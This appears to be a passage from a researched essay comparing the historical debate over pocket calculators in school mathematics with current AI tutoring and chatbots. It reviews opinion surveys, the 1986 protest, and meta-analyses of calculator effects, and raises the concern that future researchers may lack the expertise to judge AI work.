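# What the calculator debate can tell us about AI tutoring and the expertise of future researchers

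## What was the calculator argument, and why is it brought up about AI?

The calculator argument was a long dispute over whether children should use pocket calculators while they learn mathematics. It began in the early 1970s, when calculators first became cheap enough for ordinary families, and lasted for decades, most loudly in the United States. Teachers, mathematicians, parents and manufacturers all took sides. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have looked to that dispute for guidance, because schools once again face a cheap machine that can do pupils' work for them. There is also about half a century of research on how calculators affected learning, which most classroom gadgets lack.

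### How calculators reached the classroom

Calculator prices fell fast. The Bowmar Brain, the first mass-market handheld calculator, cost $245 in 1971, according to the Computer History Museum's *From Desktops to Handhelds*. In 1975, Pendleton's *Calculators in the Classroom* reported prices as low as $20, about what some textbooks cost. The historian Everill (2025) writes in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math* that shoppers could find one for $8 by 1976.

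Schools had no policy ready and, according to Everill, "were left to fend for themselves". Everill quotes a Princeton administrator who worried in 1976 that schools might avoid the question because the children already had the machines. In Scotland, a national committee on school mathematics guessed in 1977 that most senior pupils might own a calculator by the time its advice came out. That advice appears in *Calculators in the Classroom* (1977), a collection of papers for teachers from the Mathematics Council of the Alberta Teachers' Association. In the same collection, Joseph Hohlfeld of Iowa thought that pressure had already settled whether students would use calculators, and that educators could only decide what to do about it.

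Pupils used logarithm tables and slide rules before calculators, and the Scottish committee had a good explanation of why these caused little dispute. To multiply 7 by 9 with logarithm tables, a child has to look up two numbers, add them (0.845 + 0.954), look up the sum in the tables, and then work out whether the answer is 6.3, 63 or 630. It is easier to remember that the answer is 63. A child using a slide rule also has to know where the decimal point goes. The older aids were therefore useless to anyone who had not already learned a fair amount of arithmetic, whereas a six-year-old with a calculator can get the answer by pressing four keys.

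### The two positions

Supporters said that calculators would free time for understanding and problem solving. They saw arithmetic mostly as work that pupils had to get through to reach the mathematics. Hohlfeld's example was a standard lesson on π, in which pupils measure many round objects, divide each circumference by the diameter, and are meant to notice that the answer is always roughly the same. When they divide by hand, they make so many mistakes that the teacher may struggle to convince them the ratio is constant. With a calculator, they can spend the lesson measuring and re-measuring.

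Countryman and Wilson (1991), in *Living in a Mathematical World*, made a related complaint that textbook problems about cube roots kept using 8, 27, 64 and 125 because their cube roots are whole numbers. Their own pupils used calculators to work on the heights of real skyscrapers and the number of buses their school would need. Some supporters argued that calculators did more than save time. Education Week (1988) reported that the mathematician Anthony Ralston, who chaired a national task force on the curriculum, held that working on a calculator is learning by doing just as much as working on paper is.

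Opponents said that calculators would remove the practice that understanding depends on. In the popular version of this argument, people asked what children would do when the batteries died. That objection is much less convincing now that a calculator is, as the History of Science Museum's *Pocket Calculator* puts it, "simply a free app inside a smartphone".

Hohlfeld, who liked calculators, clearly stated the serious argument against them. Exercises are written to give pupils a certain experience. A pupil who uses a calculator gets the answer but misses that experience, and so probably doesn't learn what the exercise was meant to teach. Hohlfeld proposed writing new exercises, while others wanted to keep calculators out. One textbook author, in an advertisement that Education Week (1987) quoted, wanted to ban them from elementary schools because those years are "the time and the place for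 learning fundamental concepts".

One thing pupils might miss by relying on a calculator is learning number facts in both directions. A calculator will tell you that 7 × 5 is 35, but the Scottish committee noted that it is much less help in finding the factors of 35. Algebra students need to find factors all the time. One respondent to a 1974 survey of teachers, mathematicians and laymen asked, "What electronic calculator helps factor trinomials?" To factor x² + 12x + 35, for example, a student has to see that 5 and 7 multiply to 35 and add up to 12.

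The other candidate is a sense of when an answer is wrong. Mistakes on a calculator, such as a misplaced decimal point or a missed key, tend to produce answers that are far off. The committee's example was 19.35 × 21.77. Everyone will use a calculator for this, but a numerate person knows beforehand that the answer is near 400. Pendleton's article contains another example, surely an unintended one. It opens with a second grader who has used his father's calculator to find his age in seconds, and gives the result as 1 billion, 296 million, or seven years, three months and five days. But seven years and three months is about 229 million seconds, and 1,296 million seconds is about 41 years. Whether the boy, the reporter or a typesetter made the mistake, nobody seems to have noticed it before the article was printed.

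The two camps disagreed less than this suggests. In December 1974, the calculator maker Rockwell sponsored a symposium for Chicago teachers, and even there speakers argued that arithmetic still mattered. George Immerzeel, who had taught with calculators for over ten years, told the audience that people who can't do basic computation quickly are crippled because they can't estimate. Max Bell of the University of Chicago said, "I think computing is part of thinking."

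Much of the disagreement was over whether pupils should learn arithmetic before using calculators. The Scottish committee wanted them to have substantial competence in arithmetic first. Countryman and Wilson thought it unwise to make pupils prove their proficiency before using a calculator, since they could learn arithmetic and the sensible use of the machine together. In 1974 nobody could say with much confidence how either order would affect children. Bell told a questioner that he did not expect calculators to rot students' minds, but added that this would probably need more research. Lower prices could not settle the question. When Suydam (1981) reviewed the field in *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education*, prices had levelled off and availability was less and less of an issue, yet resistance in schools was still apparent.

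### The comparison with AI

People now often compare AI to calculators. *The calculator analogy*, by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, collects examples, including one from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "We adapted to calculators and changed what we tested for in math class." Altman added that AI is a more extreme case. In 2023 the College Board, which runs college entrance tests in the United States, republished part of Countryman and Wilson's essay and remarked that replacing "calculator" with "ChatGPT" would make it a current defence of AI.

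Some writers find this history reassuring. Scientific American's *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator*, an opinion piece from April 2024, notes that 72 percent of respondents in the same 1974 survey opposed giving every seventh grader a calculator, but argues that calculators "didn't set in motion the demise of mathematics education". It calls their adoption a blueprint for AI.

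In *LLMs are not calculators*, the MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson (2025) calls the comparison of large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) to pocket calculators "a dangerously misguided view", though he grants that it may be reassuring. Calculators took over a narrow skill that most people can do without, whereas language models write and summarise, and some people hold that writing is a form of thinking.

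These two mostly agree about calculators but disagree about whether AI is the same kind of thing as a calculator. Jackson, too, cites research in which calculators helped many students solve problems, though he leaves open the chance that the early critics were right.

One clear similarity is that AI, like the calculator, reached students before schools had rules for it. Simkute, Kewenig and colleagues (2025), in *The New Calculator?*, interviewed 26 students and 11 educators at two British universities and found that students used AI as a tutor or an assistant under unclear guidelines and unspoken rules. Menard's *Schools Should Judge AI by What Students Can Explain Without It* cites a June 2026 poll of American teachers in which only a third said that their school had a formal policy on student use of AI.

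### What researchers measure

*Cognitive offloading* means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it in one's head or on paper. Voinea and colleagues describe three stages of work with a tool: the student puts something in, the tool transforms it, and the student makes sense of the result. A chatbot can do all three stages, while a calculator does only the second. When friends use a calculator to split a restaurant bill, someone still has to know which numbers to add and that the next step is to divide.

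How much students offload to an AI system depends partly on how it is set up. A *general chatbot* gives full answers on request and isn't set up to teach. An *AI tutor* is an AI system set up to teach, for example by giving hints and holding back answers. Menard imagines a civics class that has to decide whether a town should cut a bus route. A general chatbot will write the essay. A teacher could instead set up an AI system to prompt the student to say which figure in the transit budget supports the claim, so the student has to go back and look. The same underlying model could run both, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on learning.

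Students can take an *aided test*, with the calculator or AI at hand, or an *unaided test*, without the tool they used in learning. Suppose that a class has learned multiplication with calculators and now has to find 23 × 48. If the pupils can use calculators, nearly all of them get 1,104, and the teacher learns what a pupil and a machine can do together, whereas a test on paper shows what each pupil can do alone. Which test matters depends on the concern. An employer who provides calculators may care only about aided work, but the opponents' claim was about what children would fail to learn, which only an unaided test measures directly. Many confident claims about calculators and AI rest on one kind of test while the reader is thinking of the other.

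Different studies use different tests with different scales, so researchers convert results into an *effect size*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, where the standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around the average:

effect size = (average with the tool − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

Researchers write the effect size as *d*, or as *g* when they correct it slightly for small samples. If students who learned without calculators average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 15, and students who learned with them average 63, the effect size is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2.

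If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average student from ahead of 50 percent of the group without calculators to ahead of about 58 percent. An effect of 0.5 would put the same student ahead of about 69 percent of that group, and an effect of −0.2 would put them ahead of about 42 percent.

A *meta-analysis* combines the effect sizes of many earlier studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. In an invented example, a study of 50 students finds an effect of 0.4, one of 200 students finds 0.1, and one of 150 students finds 0.2. The plain average is 0.23, but weighting by the number of students lowers it to 0.175 because the largest effect came from the smallest study. Voinea and colleagues draw on four meta-analyses of calculators and computers in mathematics teaching and four of language models in education, so the results for both technologies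 are in the same unit.

An average effect can mislead if it combines scores from tests taken with a tool and tests taken without it. If the tool raises aided scores by 0.6 and lowers unaided scores by 0.2, the average is +0.2, the same as for a tool that modestly improves both.

### The question of expertise

Critics of calculators worried mostly about whether pupils would manage at the shop or in next year's algebra class. They did not fear that society would run out of people able to tell whether calculators were working. That fear is reasonable with AI, because companies and governments are giving AI systems important work, including scientific research, and somebody has to judge whether the work is sound and whether the systems are behaving as they should.

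The work is also getting harder to judge. *How AI is really changing math* (Seale, 2026) puts AI's mathematical ability at the level of an elite high school student in the summer of 2025 and above top human researchers by the following spring. *Can the Recovery Mechanism Survive AI?* (Fan, 2026) argues that when earlier machines displaced workers, education prepared people for tasks that machines could not yet do. Generative AI may be the first technology to break that pattern, it argues, because it already performs at the highest skill levels.

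Jackson points out that for some problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. The examiners may therefore not need to match the systems they examine, but they still need some understanding. Kristen Howard, a McGill University librarian who trained as a historian, wrote for the American Historical Association (2026) that "expertise is what allows you to evaluate the tool." She was writing about students, who can use AI to skip the struggle that would have made them experts. Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* raises the same concern about a whole generation and calls for AI that supports learning instead of replacing it.

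People can scrutinise AI only if some of them understand the work it does. Until now, people have gained that understanding by doing a lot of the work themselves, badly at first. Will enough people still gain it if AI can do the work for them from the start?

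## Who wanted calculators in class, who objected, and how do opinions on AI compare?

Before there was much research on how calculators would affect children, teachers and parents had to guess, and pollsters recorded their guesses. Pollsters have now done the same for AI.

### Surveys of the 1970s

The survey that Scientific American cites is *Computational Skill Is Passe* (1974), by the editorial panel of the American journal *The Mathematics Teacher*. The panel did not say how many teachers, mathematicians and laymen answered, and it called them a preliminary sample, so the percentages are rough. The 72 percent who said no were rejecting a specific proposal, under which the seventh graders would have kept the calculators throughout secondary school. Some respondents objected to the cost, and one wanted to wait until eighth or ninth grade. Of the same people, 96 percent agreed that calculators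 would allow more realistic applications of mathematics, and 84 percent thought that many workers and consumers still needed fast, accurate arithmetic.

In 1979, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main American association in the field, ran a more careful survey called Priorities in School Mathematics (PRISM). The National Science Foundation paid for it, according to NCTM's *An Agenda for Action*. The survey polled educators from primary school to college, along with parents and school board members. Suydam reports that 54 percent of the professionals wanted more emphasis on calculators in the 1980s, compared with 36 percent of the lay people. Support was lower among professionals who worked closer to the classroom: 85 percent of supervisors and 74 percent of teacher educators were in favour, but only about half of teachers.

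The two groups also differed over what pupils should use calculators for:

| PRISM, 1979: share who agreed | Professionals | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Use them to check answers | 93% | 89% |
| Use them to develop ideas and concepts | 59% | 49% |
| Use them to solve word problems | 70% | 38% |
| Use them for homework | 66% | 37% |
| Use them in tests | 50% | 22% |
| Postpone them until pupils have learned written methods | 67% | 88% |

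Nearly everyone would let pupils check answers with a calculator, the use that changes least about how children learn. Two in three professionals, many of whom wanted more calculators, still wanted pupils to learn written methods first.

Researchers interviewed a random sample of 194 teachers in ten Missouri school districts the same year. 84 percent said that schools should make calculators available to children, but only 35 percent had used them in a mathematics class. That share rose from 14 percent in the primary grades to 62 percent in senior high school. Most of those who had never used them in class knew of only two uses for them: doing the sums, which they thought defeated the purpose of the lesson, and checking the sums afterwards.

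In the same sample, 80 percent thought that children should master the four basic operations first, and 43 percent expected calculators to make pupils worse at computation. The senior high teachers, who used calculators most, were also the most likely to want mastery first (89 percent, against 76 percent of primary teachers). This may be because they had to teach algebra to pupils who couldn't multiply.

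Parents' answers depended heavily on the wording. In one study of elementary schools that Suydam describes, 13 percent of parents favoured "unrestricted" calculator use, and 83 percent favoured "regulated" use.

### The 1986 protest

The NCTM endorsed calculators for all levels of school mathematics at its April 1986 meeting in Washington, and a small group of teachers picketed the hotel. Rothman (1986) reports in *Math* that one of their signs read "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained". Their leader was John Saxon, a retired Air Force test pilot who had become a mathematics teacher and then a textbook publisher in Oklahoma.

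In the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, Saxon accepts calculators in high school and perhaps in junior high. He argued that people need number sense to use a calculator intelligently, and that they get it from a great deal of dull practice, which he called "dog work". He thought a child who already has a "magic box" that gives the answers will resist this practice. Saxon said that he could give three-fourths of any number because he had worked it out over and over. He thought children who don't acquire this ability at the right age never recover. That last claim is the weakest part of his argument, and the article quotes no evidence for it.

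Saxon's argument was about the order in which children learn things, so the usual reply, that adults all have calculators anyway, doesn't really answer it. California's education department had a better reply, that pupils would use calculators only to apply skills they had already mastered. Saxon doubted that anyone could enforce this. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The great calculator debate*, he says that as a pupil he would have taken the calculator into the cloakroom. Diane Harvey, an Ohio teacher who joined the picket, said she couldn't watch 30 youngsters and tell them where they could and couldn't use a calculator.

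Both sides said they wanted to free pupils to solve problems. Supporters wanted machines to do the computation, while Steve Hake, a junior high teacher in California, wanted pupils to become so good at it that they no longer had to think about it. Both sides also had money at stake, since Saxon sold textbooks built on drill and firms like Rockwell sold calculators.

The Los Angeles Times article opens with a lesson that either side could have cited. Fourth graders in Santa Ana were planning a restaurant meal for $25, using calculators to add up the prices, tax and tip. One group spent $24.78, and a visiting teacher asked how much change they would get. Some students looked blank. After she led the class to rule out a dollar and then 50 cents, one student suggested two dimes. Supporters saw a child making a sensible estimate in a problem well above his grade level, while Saxon would presumably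 have focused on the blank looks.

### How little classrooms changed

Despite this argument, many teachers still left calculators out of their lessons in 1990, some fifteen years after prices collapsed. *Calculators and Computers*, a brief from the federal education statistics agency, NCES, draws on that year's national assessment of mathematics. Teachers reported that they never asked 47 percent of fourth graders, or 22 percent of eighth graders, to use a calculator in mathematics class. Only 3 percent of fourth graders and 19 percent of eighth graders could use one freely. But about four in five eighth graders said that they used a calculator for mathematics homework at least sometimes.

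Public opinion had hardly changed either. In 1994 the research group Public Agenda surveyed more than 1,100 Americans, and 86 percent thought students should learn arithmetic by hand before using calculators (Walsh, 1994, *School ‘Experts’ Found Out of Sync With Public*). The figure for lay people in 1979 was 88 percent, though the wording differed. When Public Agenda polled 900 professors of education in 1997, about six in ten said that young children would benefit from calculators (Los Angeles Times, *Poll Finds Gap in Views of Professors, Mainstream*). Among schoolteachers, 73 percent agreed with the public.

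In Australia, teachers did change their minds. *Calculator Use in Western Australian Primary Schools* (Sparrow and Swan, 1997) cites two surveys in which support for calculators from kindergarten to grade 3 rose from 7 percent of teachers in 1980 to 75 percent in 1990. Even so, 58 percent of the teachers of those grades rarely or never used them. In Sparrow and Swan's own 1995 survey, 72 percent of the 1,297 respondents said that all pupils should use calculators in primary school, but one teacher who gave that answer added, "Only in senior classes and only occasionally."

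### What teachers and students think of AI

In the spring of 2026, Ipsos polled 545 American schoolteachers for NPR, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. In the *NPR Education and AI Survey* (Ipsos, 2026), 40 percent of teachers called AI's effect on education negative, 9 percent positive and 49 percent mixed. *Teachers Debate AI in Classrooms* (Solis, 2026) also reports a divide among the educators Education Week surveyed. An earlier Education Week poll, from the summer of 2025, looks much more favourable, with 43 percent expecting AI to be good for teaching and learning over the next five years and 47 percent expecting it to be bad (Education Week, 2026). Much of the gap probably comes from the questions, since Education Week asked about the future and Ipsos offered "mixed" as an answer.

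Some opinions on AI resemble those in the calculator surveys. Teachers support AI in principle but worry about basic skills. In an Ipsos poll, 78 percent said schools should teach responsible use of AI, and 54 percent said the statement that AI makes critical thinking harder to learn described their views very or extremely well. *Teachers Worry AI Will Impede Students' Critical Thinking Skills* (Klein, 2025) describes a College Board report in which most educators feared that students would come to depend on AI for basic tasks, the concern closest to the old fear of the calculator as a crutch. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) describes a survey by the research organisation RAND in which nearly seven in ten middle and high school students were concerned that using AI for schoolwork was eroding their critical thinking.

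The demand to keep calculators from children until they are older is harder to compare with opinions on AI, because Ipsos did not ask when students should start using AI. But according to Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students' critical thinking* (2026), a summary of the same poll, 47 percent of high school teachers thought AI's effect was negative, compared with 32 percent of elementary teachers. Calculator critics worried most about the youngest children, whereas teachers of older students are more worried about AI, possibly because those students decide more for themselves how they work and are the ones who write essays.

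Teachers also see much less benefit for their pupils in AI than the respondents of 1974 saw in calculators. In an Ipsos poll, only 9 percent said that "AI gives students more room to explore ideas" described their views very or extremely well, and only 3 percent said the same of the idea that AI helps students who are behind to catch up. In Missouri in 1979, by contrast, teachers generally agreed that slow students should have calculators. Teachers like AI mostly for what it does for teachers. Of those who had used it in their work, 69 percent said it made them more productive. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports a similar finding from a Gallup poll, in which 64 percent of the educators who used AI said it freed time for the parts of the job they cared about most.

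Adoption has also been much faster. *Most Teachers Are Not Using AI. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2024) reported that two in three educators had not used AI tools in their classrooms in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. By 2025, 61 percent of teachers were using AI in their work and 21 percent had no plans to start, according to *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026). In November 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) found that use had held steady over the past year. Other pollsters get different figures, and it matters what they count as use. *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (GovTech, 2026) cites a survey in which 85 percent of teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year.

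These totals include a lot of lesson planning and paperwork. When Ipsos asked how many days a week students used AI in the classroom, 56 percent of teachers answered zero. The comparison is rough because one figure is for teachers and the other is for pupils, but AI use in lessons in 2026 seems about as uneven as calculator use in fourth grade was in 1990.

The bigger difference is in how students use the tools outside lessons. Children had calculators at home too, and Suydam cites a national assessment in which 75 percent of nine-year-olds owned one or had one available. But a calculator could do only the arithmetic in their homework, and schools had some control over the machines in class. Sherrill (1977), in *Survey of the Use of Hand Held Calculators in Mathematics Classes*, noted that many schools bought class sets once the price fell below $20, and teachers could put these away after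 use. Only 21 percent of teachers in the Ipsos poll said their school provided AI software for students, so many students are probably using tools that no teacher chose.

Malek Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that only 18 percent of 2,069 public school teachers had received formal guidance from administrators on using AI. In the Ipsos poll, 57 percent of teachers said that AI made it harder to assess what students know, and 39 percent now require more work by hand. Only 13 percent had redesigned assignments to allow or expect AI. Harvey's problem was watching 30 pupils in one room, but teachers now have to wonder what their pupils are doing at home.

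### Why opinion and research disagreed

By the early 1980s, most studies had found that pupils who learned with calculators did at least as well as other pupils on tests taken without them. Suydam complained that many people ignored this evidence when giving their opinions. She told the Los Angeles Times that many people think mathematics is computation, so when they hear a school will spend less time on computation, they conclude it won't teach mathematics. Some parents and teachers also had bitter memories of the "New Math", a failed reform of the 1960s.

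Everyday stories of poor arithmetic were more vivid than journal articles. When the cash registers failed at the restaurant where Harvey's son worked, the young staff couldn't add up the bills. The head of Public Agenda said that people kept meeting teenagers who couldn't make change. These stories are weak evidence against classroom calculators. Sparrow and Swan pointed out that if primary teachers hardly used calculators, something else must explain any decline in numeracy. The Missouri teachers who predicted a decline were also guessing, since most of the sample had never tried calculators in class.

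Still, the research did not settle the critics' concerns. According to the Christian Science Monitor, they objected that the studies covered only the short term and that nobody knew what would happen once calculators became a habit. The supporters' own summary of the evidence made an exception for fourth grade, one of the elementary years that Saxon wanted to protect. And someone who wanted children to learn arithmetic by hand first could accept all these findings, because a study can show that calculators do no harm on average without showing when children should start using them.

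Teachers also did much of what the critics asked. If only 3 percent of fourth graders could use a calculator freely in 1990, we can't learn much from later test scores about the effects of free use from an early age, although use at home makes this a little less clear. When people now say that the fears about calculators proved groundless, their evidence comes partly from children whose teachers had acted on those fears.

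## Did calculators weaken students' arithmetic?

Calculators probably did not weaken students' arithmetic, at least over a school year or less in classes that kept teaching arithmetic in the usual way. In well over a hundred trials, pupils who learned with calculators did, on average, about as well at arithmetic on paper as pupils who learned without them, or slightly better. But nobody has properly tested the effect of using calculators for years from an early age, which is what critics worried about most.

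### Why researchers stopped counting studies

Early reviewers tallied the results of calculator trials. In 1982, Suydam reviewed 75 studies in which teachers had added calculators to ordinary lessons. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) reports that calculator users scored as high as other pupils or higher in 79 percent of them. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it counts studies that found no clear difference as successes, and small studies tend to find no clear difference. In 1976, Suydam had complained that most of the first 24 studies were poorly designed and that many were short and had few pupils.

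Tallies also left much to the reviewer's judgement. In 1981 Rabe reviewed 26 documents and counted 14 studies that clearly favoured calculators and two that clearly went against them. A year later Neubauer reviewed 14 documents and concluded that elementary pupils should not use calculators.

*The effect of the hand-held calculator on mathematics achievement* (1976), from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, gives an idea of how big these trials were. It involved 171 sixth graders in six classes. If half the pupils in a trial that size use calculators, the researcher can't distinguish an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations from chance. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, roughly the average found later, the researcher would need about 1,700. Even that is optimistic, because these were existing classes, each with its own teacher, and one unusually good teacher could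 shift the result for a whole group.

We would expect a long run of studies to find "no significant difference" whether calculators had no effect or a small effect in either direction. Researchers had to combine the studies to tell these possibilities apart.

### Hembree and Dessart's 79 studies

Ray Hembree, a doctoral student at the University of Tennessee, combined 79 research reports on calculators, which yielded 529 effect sizes. He did this to demonstrate a general procedure for meta-analysis, then a new method, which he set out in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984). Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the results in a journal in 1986, the version people usually cite.

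Most of the 79 reports were doctoral dissertations, and all of them dated from 1969 to 1982. Journal editors are often reluctant to publish studies that found no effect, but doctoral students have to submit their dissertations whatever they find. The collection is therefore probably less skewed towards striking results than a set of journal articles would be. However, doctoral students rarely have the resources for a large or long trial.

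Each study compared students who used calculators with students who studied the same material without them. Hembree separated the results of tests taken without a calculator from those of tests taken with one. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), an evidence review for English schools, gives the averages. The effect of learning with a calculator was +0.137 on computation tests taken without one, from 57 studies, and +0.636 on tests taken with one, from 29 studies.

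The average calculator user would score at about the 55th percentile of the other group on paper (an effect of 0.137) and at about the 74th with a calculator (an effect of 0.636). On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a lead of about 2 points on paper and nearly 10 points with a calculator.

Anyone who quotes the larger number as evidence that calculators teach arithmetic is making a mistake. Saxon, who led the 1986 picket, never denied that children with calculators get more sums right. The difference between the two figures is about half a standard deviation, and most of it presumably comes from having the machine on the desk during the test. (This is only a rough estimate, since the aided and unaided averages come from partly different studies.)

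The smaller number is the relevant one for the critics' fear, and it is slightly surprising that it is positive. The averages don't show why using a calculator would make pupils better at working on paper. Perhaps pupils checked their written work and caught their mistakes sooner. Or perhaps they tried harder because they liked the subject more, since Hembree also found that calculator users had better attitudes and an "especially better self-concept in mathematics". The one worrying exception was fourth grade, where calculators seemed to damage basic skills.

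According to Hembree's summary, the benefit came from using calculators "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction". The pupils in these trials used calculators in addition to their ordinary arithmetic lessons, so the trials provide little evidence about what happens when a school drops long division because everyone owns a calculator.

### Ellington's update

By the late 1990s, the 1986 results and the calculators used in those studies were old. Aimee Ellington, another doctoral student at Tennessee, repeated the analysis with newer studies. Her dissertation covered 53 studies from 1984 to June 2000 and produced 307 effect sizes. She published a version with 54 studies in 2003.

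For unaided computation, the average effect in 2003 was −0.02, from 14 studies. That puts the average calculator user at the 49th percentile, or about a third of a point behind on a test with a standard deviation of 15. On average, these studies showed neither the small benefit that Hembree and Dessart had found nor any appreciable harm.

Her aided results are easy to misread because she sorted skills into overlapping categories. "Computational" skills are about carrying out the calculation, "conceptual" skills are about understanding the ideas behind it, and "operational" skills include both. On aided tests, the effect was +0.41 for computational skills, +0.44 for conceptual skills and +0.32 for operational skills. The operational figure can be lower than the other two when the averages come from different sets of studies.

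For computation, the aided advantage fell from 0.636 in Hembree and Dessart's meta-analysis to 0.41 in Ellington's, or from about the 74th percentile to about the 66th. Hodgen and colleagues' main table makes it look as if the advantage had halved, because it places the 0.636 next to Ellington's 0.32, which is the figure for operational skills.

| Effect of learning with a calculator | Hembree and Dessart, 1986 | Ellington, 2003 |
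|---|---|---|
| Computation, unaided test | +0.137 | −0.02 |
| Computation, aided test | +0.636 | +0.41 |
| Operational skills overall, aided test | +0.737 | +0.32 |
| Problem solving | +0.203 (unaided) | +0.22 (aided) |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.190 | +0.20 |

Results from tests taken without calculators can also be quoted selectively. Ellington's average effect was +0.17 for operational skills overall and −0.05 for conceptual skills, so supporters and critics of calculators could each quote her accurately. These effects are small. They would put the average student who had used calculators in class between about the 48th and 57th percentiles of students who hadn't.

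The two figures for problem solving measure different things, so the second does not directly replicate the first. Hembree and Dessart's 0.203 is for tests taken without calculators and leaves out fourth and seventh grade, which they reported separately, while Ellington's 0.22 is for tests taken with them. Ellington's dissertation also found that problem solving without calculators improved, so there was probably a modest benefit overall. On this evidence, supporters were right to promise one. Ellington thought the gain might be greatest where teachers had materials written for use with calculators.

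The attitude results do match, and the effect was the same size in the 1970s and a generation later. This suggests that it wasn't just novelty, which should have worn off once every home had a calculator. But novelty isn't quite ruled out, since 22 of Ellington's 54 studies used graphing calculators, which were new to classrooms in the 1990s and had larger effects on attitudes than simpler calculators did.

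Those 22 studies also limit what we can learn about arithmetic from the update. Teachers mostly use graphing calculators, which plot equations, in high school. A sixteen-year-old who uses one to learn about functions has already either learned to multiply or not. Ellington's work is the better guide to modern classrooms, but much of the evidence on whether calculators stop children from learning arithmetic in the first place still comes from the 1970s.

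An average near zero could mean that calculators made almost no difference anywhere, or that they helped in some classrooms and did damage in others. Hodgen and colleagues note that Ellington's results varied a good deal, even after she allowed for features of the studies such as the type of calculator. So pupils probably got worse at arithmetic in some classes and better in others.

### The American panel's stricter reading

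In April 2006 President George W. Bush set up the National Mathematics Advisory Panel to advise on mathematics teaching using the "best available scientific evidence". Its report, *Foundations for Success* (2008), has less than a page on calculators. The panel accepted only 11 studies as rigorous enough, and all but one were at least 20 years old. In these studies, calculators had "limited or no impact" on calculation, problem solving or understanding of concepts over periods of up to a year.

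Eleven studies is far fewer than 79 or 54, but the panel was just as strict on other topics. It accepted only eight studies on whether lessons should centre on the teacher or the students, a long-running debate in education, and ten on teaching with real-world problems. It also had no obvious reason to be especially strict about calculators, since Texas Instruments, which makes them, was one of the donors that supplemented its budget.

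Strict selection also has drawbacks. Averages from 11 studies are less precise than averages from 57. Ten of the 11 studies also date from 1988 or earlier, so the collection can include little about graphing calculators, which account for much of Ellington's evidence.

The panel's findings hardly differ from those of the two meta-analyses. "Limited or no impact" is a fair description of +0.137, and an even better one of −0.02. Hembree described his result as an improvement in the average student's skills, while the panel, looking at similar results, saw very little. The only real conflict is over problem solving, where the meta-analyses found a modest benefit and the panel didn't. That conflict is a problem for the claim that calculators raised achievement, but the panel's report can still be cited for the narrower claim that they did no harm over a year.

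Unlike the optimists, the panel said these studies could not be used to judge calculator use over several years starting in the early grades, because nobody had adequately investigated such long-term use. It asked for better research on both short-term and long-term effects.

The panel also warned that fluency would suffer "to the degree that calculators impede the development of automaticity". Automaticity means calculating quickly, accurately and without effort. The panel thought it important because a pupil who doesn't have to think about 7 × 8 has more attention left for the rest of the problem. This mechanism is plausible and close to Steve Hake's case for drill. But the warning is conditional, and it is nearly true by definition that pupils will be less fluent if calculators get in the way of automatic recall. The panel did not report evidence that they do. The algebra teachers it surveyed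 named calculator use in earlier grades as one of their concerns, but they could have been wrong about the cause of what they were seeing.

### Why the English review called the evidence strong

Ten years later, Hodgen and colleagues reviewed much the same research and concluded that calculator use "does not in general hinder students' skills in arithmetic". They rated the strength of the evidence as high, a rating they gave to few topics. They rated the evidence on mastery learning and peer tutoring as medium, and the evidence on classroom discussion as low.

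Part of the explanation is that the American panel assessed individual studies, and rejected most of them, while the English team worked mainly from existing meta-analyses. The English team had 24 questions to answer about teaching pupils aged 9 to 14, and reasoned that the studies in the meta-analyses had already been screened. They had two meta-analyses on calculators, covering 133 studies in total. They rated the quality of Ellington's as high and Hembree and Dessart's as medium, and found the results consistent. They also gave the findings full marks for relevance to English pupils on every count, including the children's ages and the topics tested. Most of the studies came from the United States, but the team saw no reason why English children should respond differently.

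Each of these judgements is defensible, though the consistency is a little less impressive than it sounds. Dessart supervised both dissertations and co-wrote the 1986 article, and Ellington followed Hembree's framework. She reviewed new studies, so her work does test whether the result holds for later pupils and calculators. But if the method was flawed, for example because its criteria for including studies were too lenient, her work may well have the same flaw.

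A third meta-analysis, by Brian Smith, combined 24 studies from 1984 to 1995 and also found no harm to paper-and-pencil skills. It shouldn't count as extra confirmation either, because nearly nine-tenths of it overlapped with Ellington's. Hodgen and colleagues left it out for that reason.

The English team also had evidence from the Calculator-Aware Number project, in which English children used calculators throughout primary school. This evidence came closest to the long-term use that the American panel had asked about. The education researcher Kenneth Ruthven later compared some of the project's pupils with pupils from ordinary schools. The project pupils were more fluent in arithmetic, understood it better, and used calculators less often, which suggests that calculators do not inevitably make children dependent on them.

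It is still hard to know how much the calculators helped, because the project schools also taught mental methods explicitly and expected children to decide sensibly when to use a calculator. The people who ran the project insisted that their curriculum was far more than the usual one with calculators "bolted on". A school that only gave out calculators would have no reason to expect the same result.

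A high rating is reasonable for the claim Hodgen and colleagues made, which is about calculators in general and mostly about the short term. They would not have given the same rating to the claim that any amount of calculator use is safe at any age, since they advised that primary pupils should not use calculators every day. A teacher who wonders whether a term with calculators will ruin a class's arithmetic can rely on the English rating, but the American panel's caution matters more for a government deciding what five-year-olds should do for the next decade.

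### What the trials could not show

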